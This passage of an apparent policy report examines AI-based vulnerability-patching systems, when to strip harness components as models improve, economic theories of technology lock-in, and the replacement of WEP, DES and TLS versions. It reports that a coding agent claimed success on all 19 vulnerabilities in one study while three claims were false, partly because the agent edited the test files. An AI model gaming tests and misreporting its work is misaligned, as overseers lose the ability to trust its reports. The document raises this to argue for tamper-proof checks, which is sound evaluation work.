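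Buttercup's design also reflects the models of its time. According to Zhang and colleagues, Trail of Bits avoided the most capable models because it believed a mid-range one would be enough if engineers divided the problem well. In the later test, Buttercup's component for finding relevant code failed on 23.5% of the tasks, so the system produced no patch for them. A better model could not have fixed these failures, because the harness would not have given it the code to repair.

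RoboDuck also gave up in some cases when it could not apply a patch to the code, but that would have been a fault with any model.

### What purpose-built systems still add

The three contest systems were both specialised and a year old, so either their specialisation or their age could explain their poor results. In two studies from October 2026, newer specialised systems beat general agents running on the same models, which suggests that age matters.

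*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that patches software vulnerabilities, starting with three agents that work separately. One traces how an attacker's input reaches the flaw, another reproduces the flaw, and a third works out which behaviour a patch must block and which it must preserve. A reviewing agent checks that their evidence agrees before another agent writes the patch, and a second reviewer checks the result. The researchers compared the system with two general agents, Codex and OpenCode, on 230 vulnerabilities from the public collection PatchEval. It beat the better of the two by 8.3 percentage points on the small model Qwen3.8-27B, 5.7 on GLM-5.2 and 1.3 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model on which all three systems did best.

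In other results, the harness does not consistently matter less as models improve. On a second collection, SEC-bench, the leads on the same three models were 6.3, 16.7 and 6.3 points. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern, with a different purpose-built system leading Codex by more on the model on which both did better. On 169 of the PatchEval vulnerabilities, that system repaired 39.6% with GPT-5.6-Luna, against 34.3% for Codex, and 71.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, against 43.8%.

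Part of that last gap may come from a poor match between Codex and another company's model. In tests by Shi and colleagues, OpenCode scored almost ten points higher than Codex with the same DeepSeek model. A supplier can make its product look good by comparing it with a weak general agent, so a buyer should ask for results against at least two. Both October studies also tested their authors' own systems on published vulnerabilities, some of which the models may have seen in training. On SEC-bench, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the general agents' patches closely matched the developers' original fixes.

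Purpose-built systems also seemed to make fewer mistakes in the contest itself. Between 16% and 21% of the two best teams' patches were wrong, compared with 38% to 46% of those from the two simple agents that Zhang and colleagues tried afterwards. However, the contest systems worked under different conditions, as they had to find the flaws themselves and could hold back a patch they doubted. Specialisation also did not guarantee accuracy, since fewer than a third of the patches from two other finalists were correct.

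General agents have since narrowed this gap, and the best now come close to the contest's leaders without a purpose-built harness. In Team Atlanta's 2026 test, about 20% of the patches from the best combinations passed the automatic checks but were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the more accurate contest systems all ran extra checks on their patches. They tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch. An engineer can add such checks to a general agent too, so they can be kept when the rest of an old harness is dropped.

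Specialised harnesses can also save money. MAPTA cost about 21 cents per task on GPT-5, compared with 27 cents for Codex. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Claude Code typically used about 180,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that suppliers charge for) per successful repair, while the fixed sequence of steps on GPT-5 used about 8,000. An agency with thousands of routine flaws could try the cheaper system first and send its failures to a general agent. Specialised harnesses and general agents may also complement each other. Claude Code failed to repair an endless loop in the ZooKeeper software, but the team of agents on GPT-5 succeeded.

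### Sorting the parts of one system

One way to sort the parts of a harness is to imagine an excellent human programmer doing the model's job. She would not need anyone to divide the work into steps or choose which files she could read, but she would still need a working copy of the software, a way to test her changes, permission to make them and a record of what she had done. A better model does not remove these needs, because they come from the environment the model works in.

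The table applies this test to the patching part of Atlantis. The contest system ran without human involvement, so the last two rows show what an agency would have to add.

| Part | Why it is there | What to expect with a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of one function per patch | Earlier models planned large changes badly | Remove it, because some repairs need changes in several places |
| Fixed template for each attempt | Earlier models needed a set routine | Remove it, because it adds cost and restricts the search |
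| Specially trained model that fetches related code | The patching model did not find everything it needed | Probably remove it, because general agents search for themselves |
| Separate step to find the cause of a flaw | A model may start a patch before it understands the problem | Test it, because results differ between models |
| Eight patching agents of different designs | No single agent was reliable enough | Keep fewer |
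| Model that judges finished patches | Automatic tests miss some errors | Keep the step and update the model |
| Build environment for each project | Each project compiles in its own way | Keep it, and change it when the project changes |
| Crashing inputs and project tests | Somebody has to find out whether the patch works | Keep them and make them stricter |
| Permissions | The agency decides what the system may change | Keep them |
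| Audit log | Staff and investigators need to know what happened | Keep it |

Some parts of a design combine a fact about the world with a guess about the model. During the contest's semifinal, Team Atlanta had to patch a flaw in the web server Nginx, and the patch depended on two definitions elsewhere in the code. Only 5 of 20 attempts compiled without those definitions, while 18 compiled with them. Team Atlanta later trained a model to retrieve such information. Any programmer, human or AI, still needs those definitions, but a current agent can usually search for them without a specially trained helper.

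The eight patching agents are another mixed case. In 2026 Team Atlanta collected patches from several general agents and asked a model to choose the best one. The results matched or beat those of the best single agent, so variety still helped, but using more than three candidates didn't reliably improve them.

The parts of a design that concern the world also go out of date, but for different reasons. A build environment stops working when a project changes its compiler, whichever model the agency uses. Tests can become too weak as models improve. In Shen and colleagues' results, four agents stopped the original crash in 96% to 98% of tasks, but their scores under the full set of checks ranged from 42.3% to 59.2%. An agency that had kept only the original check could not have told the best agent from a much worse one.

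The tests also have to be ones the agent can't change. Claude Code reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities in the study by Xu and colleagues. When the researchers ran the tests themselves, they found three of the reports were wrong, because the patched program failed its tests or the agent had changed the test files.

The agency will still need its permission rules, such as a ban on sending source code outside the agency, even if a future harness enforces them differently. Anthropic explains that when an agent uses a general command line, the harness receives only a line of text, which makes it hard to tell harmless actions from dangerous ones. If an action has its own tool, such as one for sending data to an outside service, the harness can require a person's approval and log the exact request. Anthropic expects to need fewer of these tools where a second model can judge whether a command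 is safe, but still sees a place for them in some high-stakes actions.

### Removing parts when a new model arrives

The table gives expectations, and an agency can check them by experiment. It needs a set of vulnerabilities whose correct repairs it knows, preferably from its own code and never published, so that the model cannot have seen the answers. When a new model arrives, engineers can run it on this set in three arrangements:

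1. The old model in the existing harness, as a baseline.
2. The new model in the existing harness.
3. The new model in a general coding harness, with the agency's own build environments, tests, permissions and logs around it.

If the third arrangement does as well as the second at a similar cost, the agency can drop all the parts that compensated for the old model's weaknesses. If the second does better, something in the old harness still helps, and engineers can remove parts one at a time to find out what.

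Engineers should also test removing parts in combination. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the full system running on GLM-5.2 repaired 73.0% of the PatchEval vulnerabilities. Replacing the group of agents that diagnosed flaws with a single agent lowered the result by 3.9 points, and doing the same to the group that wrote patches lowered it by 5.2 points. When one agent did both jobs, the result fell by 12.2 points, more than the two separate losses combined. Each group had been catching some of the other's mistakes, so an engineer who tested them only separately would have underestimated how much each contributed.

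One run of each harness is not enough to compare them. In the study by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex solved 70 of 104 tasks in each of its two runs on GPT-5, but each run solved 11 tasks that the other missed. With that much variation, a difference of three or four tasks between two harnesses is almost no evidence that one is better.

The number of apparent successes is also the wrong measure for parts that check the work, because removing a good check raises it. When Shen and colleagues left out their comparison of program outputs, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points. They read all 18 Codex patches that only this check had rejected, and none had fixed the vulnerability. An agency that chose the highest-scoring arrangement would have dropped the check. Engineers should instead judge a check by how many bad patches it stops and how many good ones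 it wrongly rejects.

Permissions and logs need a different kind of test. To test permissions, engineers can tell the agent in an isolated copy of the system to do something forbidden and see whether the harness blocks it. To test logs, they can ask a colleague to reconstruct a run from the log alone. Neither test requires removing a safeguard from the live system.

Model fees for these experiments are modest. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 to run 11 agents on 213 tasks, or just under $3 per attempt. At that price, testing three arrangements on 50 vulnerabilities, with three runs each, would cost about $1,250. Expert review of the patches costs more. It took about a person-week for each agent that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the agency should budget for it every time it changes the model.

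## How an early design becomes hard to replace

An agency may keep an old system even after tests show that a new one works better. The agency may depend on improvements made over years of use, on other organisations that have not switched, on skills that apply only to the old system, or on rules written for that system.

### Technologies that improve with use

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied what happens when two new technologies compete and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, a property economists call increasing returns. A code scanner has increasing returns if, for example, its supplier uses customers' verdicts on its warnings to reduce false alarms for later customers.

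Arthur illustrated the danger with a table of payoffs, which the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1998) reproduce in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article that disputes his conclusion. The table gives the value of each technology to a new adopter, depending on how many people have already adopted that technology. These are some of its columns:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
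|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 |

Adopters arrive one at a time. The first can get 10 from A or 4 from B, and takes A. Later adopters all take A too, because it has improved while B, which nobody has used, is still worth 4. After 100 adoptions, the next person gets 20 from A, but would get 34 from B if the first hundred had chosen it.

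None of the early adopters chose badly for themselves. If each payoff in the full table applies to a successive group of ten adopters, the first 30 get a total of 330 from A and would have got 210 from B. B's total catches up at the seventieth adopter, and after a hundred it leads by 1,750 to 1,450. So the early adopters would have needed to be paid to choose B for the benefit of later ones, and Arthur points out that there is no market in which they could get that payment.

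Chance can also decide the winner. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) had already set out a fuller model, in which adopters have different tastes and arrive in random order. Suppose that half of all agencies write mostly in C and get a value of 10 from scanner A but 7 from scanner B. The other half write mostly in Java, and for them the values are reversed. Each earlier adopter adds 0.4 to a scanner's value. At first every agency picks its favourite. But if A happens to get eight adopters ahead, its lead adds 3.2 to its value for a Java agency, which is more than the 3 the agency loses by giving up B, so from then on every agency picks A.

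With these numbers, one scanner gets eight ahead after 64 adoptions on average. If each adopter adds 0.8 instead, a lead of four is enough, and the average falls to 16. Simulations in Robin Cowan's dissertation, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, support the same conclusion: the more a technology improves with use, the sooner the market settles on one option and the more likely that option is to be inferior. If the market settles on A, its advantage grows with every adoption, so the subsidy needed to make newcomers choose B grows without limit.

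Arthur's adopters can choose either technology from the start, whereas a defence built by stronger AI does not exist yet. If 60 agencies have adopted A by the time a rival appears, the next agency gets 16 from A, and the rival has to offer more than that with no users. Wide early deployment therefore raises the standard that a replacement has to meet. A better AI model may meet it easily, because an agency benefits from a more capable model even if nobody else uses it. The standard is harder to meet for a new way of classifying flaws if the old one comes with past verdicts from 60 agencies.

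Cowan (1990) gives an example from nuclear power. The US Navy adopted light-water reactors early, for submarines, and put a lot of work into developing them. When a market for civilian power appeared, these reactors had a long head start and became entrenched before other types were ready. Cowan treats light water as an inferior technology for power stations, though Liebowitz and Margolis include nuclear reactors in a list of lock-in stories that they think economists should question. Whether or not light water was inferior, the first big customer had different needs from the later ones. If an intelligence agency is the first large user of an AI-based defence, hospitals may later inherit a design that assumes a staff of full-time analysts.

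### Waiting for others to move

Some defences work only if several organisations use the same one. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA might warn each other about suspicious customers through a shared alert system. If a better system appears, a company that switches on its own stops receiving the others' alerts.

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether firms can get stuck with an inferior standard when all of them would gain by switching together. They showed that this does not happen if the firms have the same preferences and know it. The last firm will switch once all the others have. The firm before it can predict this, so it switches too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm.

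Companies that are unsure what the others want can get stuck with an old system. Suppose two DNA companies would each gain 5 if both moved to the new alert system, but a company that moved alone would lose 10. Going first is worthwhile only if a company thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to follow. If each puts the chance at 60%, neither moves, even though both would have been glad to follow. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. Talking beforehand can prevent it when both want the new system, but can make it more likely when they disagree. A company that prefers the old system might have followed reluctantly if the other had moved first, but once it announces its preference, the other may never move.

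In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner looked at users who arrive over time. The first users of a new technology have few others to share it with for a while, and most of the benefit goes to people who join later, so a good replacement may never get started. The opposite problem, which they call excess momentum, can occur when newcomers all choose the new technology without considering the harm to people who cannot leave the old one. For example, if the large DNA companies left the shared alert system, small laboratories that could not afford to follow would receive fewer warnings, and a dangerous customer might go to them.

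Farrell and Saloner showed that a supplier can change which technology wins by announcing a product before it is ready, because some users then wait for it. Arthur found that expectations about what others will choose can strengthen lock-in, since users who expect one technology to win have an extra reason to choose it now. A government that calls its pilot "the future national platform" may therefore create some lock-in before the pilot has produced any results.

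### Skill at the old system

An organisation that works alone can also get stuck. Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, modelled a user who becomes more productive with a technology by learning to use it. Each technology limits how productive the user can become, so in the long run the user can improve only by moving to better ones. But every move makes some of the user's skill useless, and a larger leap makes more of it useless.

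A simplified version of the model shows how this can stop an expert from moving. Let *x* be the share of a technology's potential that a user loses through not knowing it well enough. Output with the old technology is then 1 − *x*. The new technology has *g* times the potential, but the user now loses *αx* + *e*, where *α* measures how closely the two technologies resemble each other and *e* is the loss from what is new to everybody. A user who cares only about immediate output should switch if

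*g*(1 − *αx* − *e*) > 1 − *x*

With *g* = 1.2, *α* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.25, a beginner with *x* = 0.5 produces 0.5 with the old technology and 0.6 with the new one, so the beginner switches. An expert with *x* = 0 produces 1 with the old technology and 0.9 with the new one, so the expert stays. Once the beginner masters the new technology, they produce 1.2 and overtake the expert, who still produces 1.

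An expert who looked further ahead would accept a drop to 0.9 to reach 1.2 later. The drop is harder to justify if another new technology will arrive before the staff have mastered this one. If an agency's reviewers need six months to get used to a scanner, and the agency expects a better one every six months, they could spend all their time relearning. The agency might reasonably skip some generations, but skipping could become a habit.

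In this model, the learning that helps to justify early deployment can also make people unwilling to replace the defence. Knowledge about the options has a similar effect. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) summarises another model by Cowan, in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. After a year with one scanner, an agency knows its failure rate and has worked around its worst faults, but has seen a rival only in a demonstration. A cautious manager will prefer the known scanner even if the rival is probably better. One remedy is to spend part of the trial budget on a second system, so that the agency learns about both.

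This kind of lock-in depends on how much of the learning carries over to the new technology. If *α* is 1 and *e* is 0 in the formula above, beginners and experts both gain 20% by switching, so nobody has a reason to stay with the old one. *Disruption Costs, Learning by Doing, and Technology* (2015) cites research by Tyre and Hauptman, who list what makes the arrival of a new technology disruptive, including unfamiliar technical features, earlier knowledge that no longer applies, and working practices that do not fit.

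When an agency replaces its code scanner, what staff have learned about the agency and its software should carry over well. If a reviewer has learned that a certain project treats crashes on malformed files as harmless, or a manager has found that three engineers can deal with 40 warnings a week, that knowledge is useful with any scanner. But a reviewer who has learned that the current scanner's "medium" warnings about memory are usually wrong will have to start again with the next one. A team can roughly estimate how much of its knowledge is tied to a product by listing what it has learned in the past three months and marking the items that mention the product.

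### Certificates, purchasing rules, jobs and blame

Liebowitz and Margolis think lock-in to inferior technology is rare or non-existent in private markets, because somebody can usually make money by ending it. They are less confident about institutions that do not work like markets, including the state and precedent-based law. A person with a better legal rule cannot get rich by selling it, so a bad rule may last a long time. This exception matters to many buyers of AI-based defences, because they are public bodies or regulated companies.

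Certification can keep an old design in use because it applies to a particular product, and sometimes to a particular version. If a regulator takes nine months to approve a scanner and a better model comes out every four months, a hospital that may use only approved scanners will always be at least two models behind. The old scanner remains legal, so the hospital can avoid the process by keeping it. Security protocols have had similar trouble with approvals and old equipment.

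Purchasing rules can also make an early design hard to replace if officials write the next tender by describing what they already own. A requirement that a scanner "assign each warning a severity from one to five" may exclude a system that sends tested patches instead of warnings. The officials may not have meant to favour the current supplier, whose contract is a separate source of lock-in.

Jobs can also depend on a design. If an agency hires eight people and a manager to sort a scanner's warnings, their jobs and budget make sense only while the scanner produces a lot of warnings. These people know the system best, so the agency will ask them whether to replace it. Even if their advice is honest, they may give more weight than others would to what the old system does well.

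The risk of legal liability or blame discourages managers from replacing an approved tool. If an approved scanner misses a flaw, the manager who kept it can show that they followed the procedure, but a manager who replaced it with a better one and then suffered a breach has to justify the change. In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported a lack of accepted criteria for judging such systems. Without those criteria, the manager may be unable to prove that the new scanner was better.

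Stronger AI should reduce some of these costs. Coding agents can already write much of the software that connects a new scanner to old databases and translate years of records into another format, but they cannot grant a certificate or be held responsible for a breach. They may also create a new dependence. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI systems take over writing software, control over the tools, infrastructure and knowledge behind that work becomes more important. If an agency lets one company's agents build and maintain all its connections, those agents may be hard to replace even when the scanner is not.

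### The argument over QWERTY

These explanations show how lock-in could happen, but economists disagree about how often it does, and much of their argument has concerned typewriters. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David described how the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s, survived competition from a layout that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s. David accepted a claim that Dvorak's layout was so much faster that an employer would recover the cost of retraining typists within ten days after the training ended. Yet typists did not learn it because few offices had the machines, and offices did not buy the machines because few typists could use them. It was cheap for manufacturers to rearrange the keys but expensive to retrain typists.

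Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Dvorak keyboard probably was not better than QWERTY. As their 1998 article recounts, they traced most of the claims for it to Dvorak's own writings. Dvorak had supervised a US Navy study often cited in its favour, and they judged the study plainly rigged. Other studies found little or no advantage. They also argued that a large firm could have retrained its typists without waiting for anyone else, and would have done so if the gains had been large.

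Liebowitz and Margolis found a better-documented contest in home video, where a head start of about two years did not protect Betamax against VHS, which had an advantage that customers could see. They report that Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, with one-hour tapes, and had the American market almost to itself until 1977, when RCA brought out a VHS machine that could record for four hours, long enough for a film or a football game. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Reviewers found no consistent difference in picture quality, contrary to the popular story that Betamax was superior. Broadcasters, who rarely exchanged tapes with home users, standardised on Sony's format because it was easier to edit.

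Liebowitz and Margolis also object that if adopters could see all of Arthur's table and knew that a hundred people would eventually join, they might all choose B from the beginning. A company that owned B could also offer discounts to early adopters and recover the money from later ones. In the table, a hundred adopters get a total of 1,750 from B and 1,450 from A, so B's owner could afford to outbid A's. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which does not follow from the table.) They add that this kind of lock-in requires B to start out worse and improve faster, but network effects would usually help two rivals about equally.

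David answered his critics in *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for 'Historical Economics'* (2001). He argued that path dependence describes how a process unfolds, whether or not the result is inefficient, and that governments can help most by keeping options open until people know more. In their 2006 survey, Farrell and Klemperer concluded that markets with strong network effects tend to tip towards one product and that it is often too hard for later rivals to enter. They favoured policies that make products compatible.

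QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that people stay with bad technology, and the video case shows that they sometimes switch quickly. But the remedies Liebowitz and Margolis describe work only if an owner can pay for the change or buyers can switch without anyone else's agreement. AI companies have plenty of reason to help customers move to their newest models, but nobody has a similar reason to pay for replacing a free alert format that thirty DNA companies share. A supplier's discount also will not make a regulator approve a product sooner.

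### Losses that a buyer could have avoided

In their 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees, to separate ordinary persistence from real mistakes. A code scanner could produce any of them:

| Degree | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists and does no harm | An agency still uses the report format it chose in 2026, and no other would have served it better |
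| Second | The choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time | An agency files every finding under a line of source code. Later scanners mostly find flaws in how whole systems interact, which nobody had predicted |
| Third | The choice proves worse, and people had both the information and a practical way to avoid it | An agency expects to change scanners within two years, but lets its reviewers' verdicts pile up in a form that only the present scanner can read |

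A defender should worry most about third-degree losses, which the agency could have foreseen and avoided when it made its choice. Second-degree losses are regrettable, but an agency that tried to rule them all out would never deploy anything.

The alternative must also have been worth its cost. Suppose an agency could pay $20,000 at the start for a way to export its scanner's verdicts, and rebuilding them later would cost $300,000. If the agency thinks there is a 60% chance it will change scanners, the export function saves $180,000 on average, so refusing it would be a mistake. If the chance is only 5%, the average saving is $15,000, which is less than the function costs, so refusing is reasonable even if the agency later does change scanners.

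For most technologies the lower figure might be realistic. Buyers of AI-based defences have much less excuse, because they already expect a stronger model. Some of their losses will still be of the second degree, meaning they could not have been foreseen, but anyone can foresee that a successor will need the old records and someone's approval.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that third-degree losses should be rare because the people who would gain from avoiding them will pay to do so. Inside an organisation, those people may not control the money. The $20,000 comes out of this year's project budget, while the $300,000 will be a problem for whoever runs the project in 2028. A reviewer looking for avoidable losses can start with costs that fall on someone other than the person making the choice.

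### Estimating how likely a design is to stick

The questions below cover each cause of lock-in. People should answer them separately for each part of a defence, since an agency may be able to change its model in an afternoon but need years of negotiation to change its reporting format.

| Question | Easier to replace | More likely to stick |
|---|---|---|
| How many other organisations would have to move at the same time? | None | Several, with nobody in charge |
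| Has the system improved because others use it, and would a replacement inherit the improvements? | It works as well alone, or the data can move | The improvements exist only inside this product |
| What have staff learned from using it? | Mostly facts about their own systems and attackers | Mostly the habits of this product |
| How long would staff do worse after a change? | Much less time than it takes for the next better design to arrive | As long or longer |
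| Does a law, certificate or tender describe this product or its method? | It describes only the result | It names the product, version or method |
| Who would take the blame if a replacement failed? | The same people as if the old system failed | Whoever proposed the change |
| Do any jobs or budgets exist only because of this design? | No | Yes, and their holders advise on replacing it |
| Would anyone gain enough from the change to pay for it? | Yes, such as a rival supplier | No, because the gains are spread thinly |
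| Does the organisation have recent experience of an alternative? | It runs one alongside | It has only seen demonstrations |

Nobody has measured how much each answer in the last column should count, and the number of answers is not a probability. Answers about other organisations and official approval probably deserve the most weight, because an agency cannot change those things by itself, whereas it can cross-train its staff or run a second scanner whenever it likes.

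A three-month scanner trial at one agency would be fairly easy to replace. The agency can leave without asking anyone, its staff have had little time to adapt, and rival suppliers would gladly help it switch. The main risk is that someone turns the trial's set-up into a rule for every other agency. A shared alert system for DNA companies would probably be hard to replace from its first year, even if the model inside it were excellent. The companies would have to leave together, and each would have learned how far to trust the others' alerts. If a regulator then required them to use the system, they would also need permission to stop.

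## What happened when security standards were outgrown

A buyer wondering how long an early AI defence might stay in place can look at older security standards. Since the 1970s, engineers have had to replace several that huge numbers of people relied on. For each one, it helps to know what early use taught, what kept the old design in place, how long the replacement took and what finally made users switch.

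*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the early internet as evidence that early design choices can shape a technology for a long time. But the best-known cases are not a fair sample, because researchers study replacements that drag on for twenty years or lead to a famous theft, not ones that go smoothly over a weekend. We can therefore learn from these cases how a replacement gets stuck, but not how often.

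### Wi-Fi encryption

The first Wi-Fi standard, published in 1997, included an encryption method called WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy), which aimed to make a radio link about as private as a cable. For each packet of data, WEP combined the network's secret key with a 24-bit number to generate a stream of random-looking bits, *K*, and added this stream to the message. The number travelled openly with the packet so that the receiver could generate the same stream. But two packets with the same number also had the same stream, and an eavesdropper could cancel it out by adding the encrypted packets together:

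(*P*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two messages, and ⊕ means adding them bit by bit without carrying. Anyone who could guess one message could read the other. There were only about 16.8 million possible numbers, so a busy network could use them all in about five hours. In 2001 cryptographers found a worse flaw, which let an attacker work out the secret key by collecting enough packets. Free programs soon automated the attack.

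Cryptographers already knew that reusing a keystream was a mistake, so a careful review could have caught the flaw before anybody sold a WEP device. But most of the close scrutiny came after people had started using the devices.

WEP stayed in use because most Wi-Fi devices encrypted data on a chip designed for it, and their processors were too weak to run a much better cipher. The standards group therefore worked on two replacements. The first, WPA, had to run on the old chips after a software upgrade, without slowing them down much. It kept WEP's cipher and added protections around it, such as a different key for each packet. Its check for altered messages had a strength of only about 20 bits, so a forger could expect to succeed about once in a million tries. To limit forgery attempts, WPA made a device stop communicating for a minute if it detected two forgeries within a minute, which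 gave attackers an easy way to take a network offline. The second replacement, WPA2, arrived in 2004. It used the much stronger cipher AES and usually needed new hardware.

Lindroos, Hakkala and Virtanen (2021), in *A systematic methodology for continuous WLAN abundance and security analysis*, describe the original WPA as a short-term fix, but it lasted much longer. According to *Practical Side Channel Attacks Against WPA TKIP*, the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that certifies devices, began to phase it out only in 2015, and then only partly.

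WEP also disappeared slowly. Seven years after the attack that recovered WEP keys, a survey reported by The Register (2008) found that WPA encryption protected 75% of home networks in Paris, 61% in New York and 48% in London. The rest used WEP or no encryption. Lindroos and colleagues cite a later survey of 100,000 Romanian networks, in which 3% still used WEP. In their own survey of 720 networks in a Finnish city, 1% used WEP and 5% used the original WPA, while 18% of the WPA2 networks still accepted the original WPA as an alternative.

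These surveys do not show why people stopped using WEP, but the most likely reason is that they replaced their routers. About 40% of the Finnish networks still had their factory-set names. Owners who never open the settings will change their encryption only when they replace the router.

The breach at the American retailer TJX shows how much harm a slow replacement can allow. An intruder entered its systems in July 2005, when its shops were using WEP. TJX believed the intruder first got in through the wireless networks of two shops, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention* (2007). At the end of September 2005, TJX decided to replace WEP with WPA. The conversion took two years, and data thefts continued until December 2006, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's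 *Inadequate Security Safeguards Led to TJX breach, Commissioners Say* (2007). The breach affected an estimated 45 million payment cards.

WEP was only one cause of the TJX breach. The Canadian regulators also criticised the company for collecting too much information, keeping it too long and monitoring its systems poorly. But by 2005 anyone in the industry could have known that WEP was broken, and a software upgrade had been available for about two years. In Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme this was a third-degree loss, because TJX had the information it needed to avoid the loss and a practical way to do so.

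Introducing WEP in the first place is easier to defend. Lindroos and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of Auckland in which only 40% of networks had any encryption switched on. For many users the real alternative to WEP was no protection, and even a weak cipher kept out casual eavesdroppers.

### DES, triple DES and AES

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a block cipher, which uses a secret key to scramble data in blocks of a fixed size. Banks and many other organisations followed. DES had a 56-bit key, so an attacker could break it by trying all 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible keys. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated, also in 1977, that a machine costing $20 million could do this in about a day. Officials nevertheless renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993.

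| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | DES becomes a US federal standard |
| 1997 | Volunteers pool their computers and find a DES key in about three months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts looking for a successor |
| 1998 | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, builds a machine for under $250,000 that finds a key in 56 hours |
| 1999 | NIST makes triple DES the preferred version and allows single DES only in older systems |
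| 2001 | The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) becomes a federal standard |
| 2005 | The government withdraws DES |
| 2016 | Researchers show a practical attack on long connections that use triple DES |
| 2023 | NIST's permission to encrypt new data with triple DES ends on 31 December |

Triple DES was a way to keep using the old cipher. It encrypts each block with one key, decrypts the result with a second and encrypts it again with a third. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave ordinary DES, so new equipment could exchange data with old equipment. Manufacturers could also reuse their existing circuits. This suited banks, which had built DES into cash machines and payment terminals.

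The extra keys put an exhaustive search out of reach, but triple DES still encrypted data in 64-bit blocks. After a connection has encrypted about 2³² blocks, or 34 gigabytes, there is a good chance that two encrypted blocks will be identical, and each match leaks something about the data. In 1977 that was an enormous amount of traffic. By 2016 researchers could collect enough from one long web connection to recover a login cookie. AES uses 128-bit blocks, so the same problem arises only after about 2⁶⁴ blocks.

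An old harness with a new AI model keeps some limits of the original design, such as Atlantis's rule of one function per patch, just as triple DES kept some limits of DES.

Early use of DES also improved its successor, AES. Cryptographers had an important cipher to attack, and in studying it they published two general methods of attack, differential and linear cryptanalysis. When NIST held an open competition to choose AES, cryptographers could try both methods on all 15 candidates. If governments had waited for a cipher good enough to last, its designers would have known less about how ciphers fail.

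Most of the delay came after the need to replace DES was clear. NIST chose and published AES in less than five years, but triple DES remained approved for encrypting new data for another 22. The 1998 DES-cracking machine showed that single DES was no longer secure, and official deadlines eventually ended its use in government. Triple DES was a safe enough stopgap for most of that time, so its users had little reason to hurry.

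### TLS 1.3 and the devices that blocked it

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Its latest version, TLS 1.3, is the closest precedent for an old defence getting in the way of a better one.

When a TLS connection starts, the browser sends the newest TLS version it supports, and the server should reply with the newest version that both support. Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that mistakes in this step are hard to notice, because a server that mishandles unknown versions works normally until a new version appears. By then the faulty code may be on thousands of machines.

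This had already happened with TLS 1.2. Some older servers disconnected when a browser offered it, so browsers retried with earlier versions, going back as far as SSL 3.0 if necessary. But an attacker on the network could fake these failures to make a browser use SSL 3.0 even when the website supported a newer version. In October 2014 researchers published POODLE, an attack that could reveal information encrypted with SSL 3.0. The retries had exposed most of the web to a flaw in a protocol that hardly anyone still needed. Firefox stopped retrying with earlier versions in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, after owners had fixed most of the faulty servers.

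The designers of TLS 1.3 hoped that server operators had learned from this, but more than 3% of servers still disconnected when a browser offered the new version. So the designers labelled the browser's first message as TLS 1.2 and put the real list of versions in an extra field, which old servers ignored. Most servers behaved correctly after this change.

The next obstacle was middleboxes, devices that sit between the user and the website. Many are defences that companies and schools use to look for malicious or forbidden content, and some decrypt the traffic to do so. In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox switched on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and many connections that had worked with TLS 1.2 failed. An employee of a school district in Maryland reported that thousands of its laptops and PCs had stopped working, according to SecurityWeek's *TLS Bug in Blue Coat Proxy Breaks Chromebooks,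 PCs*. Months earlier, Google had told the manufacturer of the district's inspection device about TLS 1.3. After the failures, Google released an update that turned TLS 1.3 off.

The device came from Blue Coat, whose product had been the only one in a recent comparison to preserve the full security of TLS connections. But the researchers had tested the products with TLS 1.2. A buyer who had chosen the best available device would still have blocked the next version, TLS 1.3.

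Sullivan thinks it would be unfair to blame only the manufacturers. Their developers tested devices against the traffic they saw, and some parts of TLS had looked the same for about twenty years. The written standard allowed those parts to change, but the devices treated them as fixed. Engineers call it protocol ossification when a protocol loses its ability to change because deployed equipment assumes its present form. Sullivan borrows Google engineer Adam Langley's comparison to a door hinge, which is more likely to rust shut if people rarely open the door.

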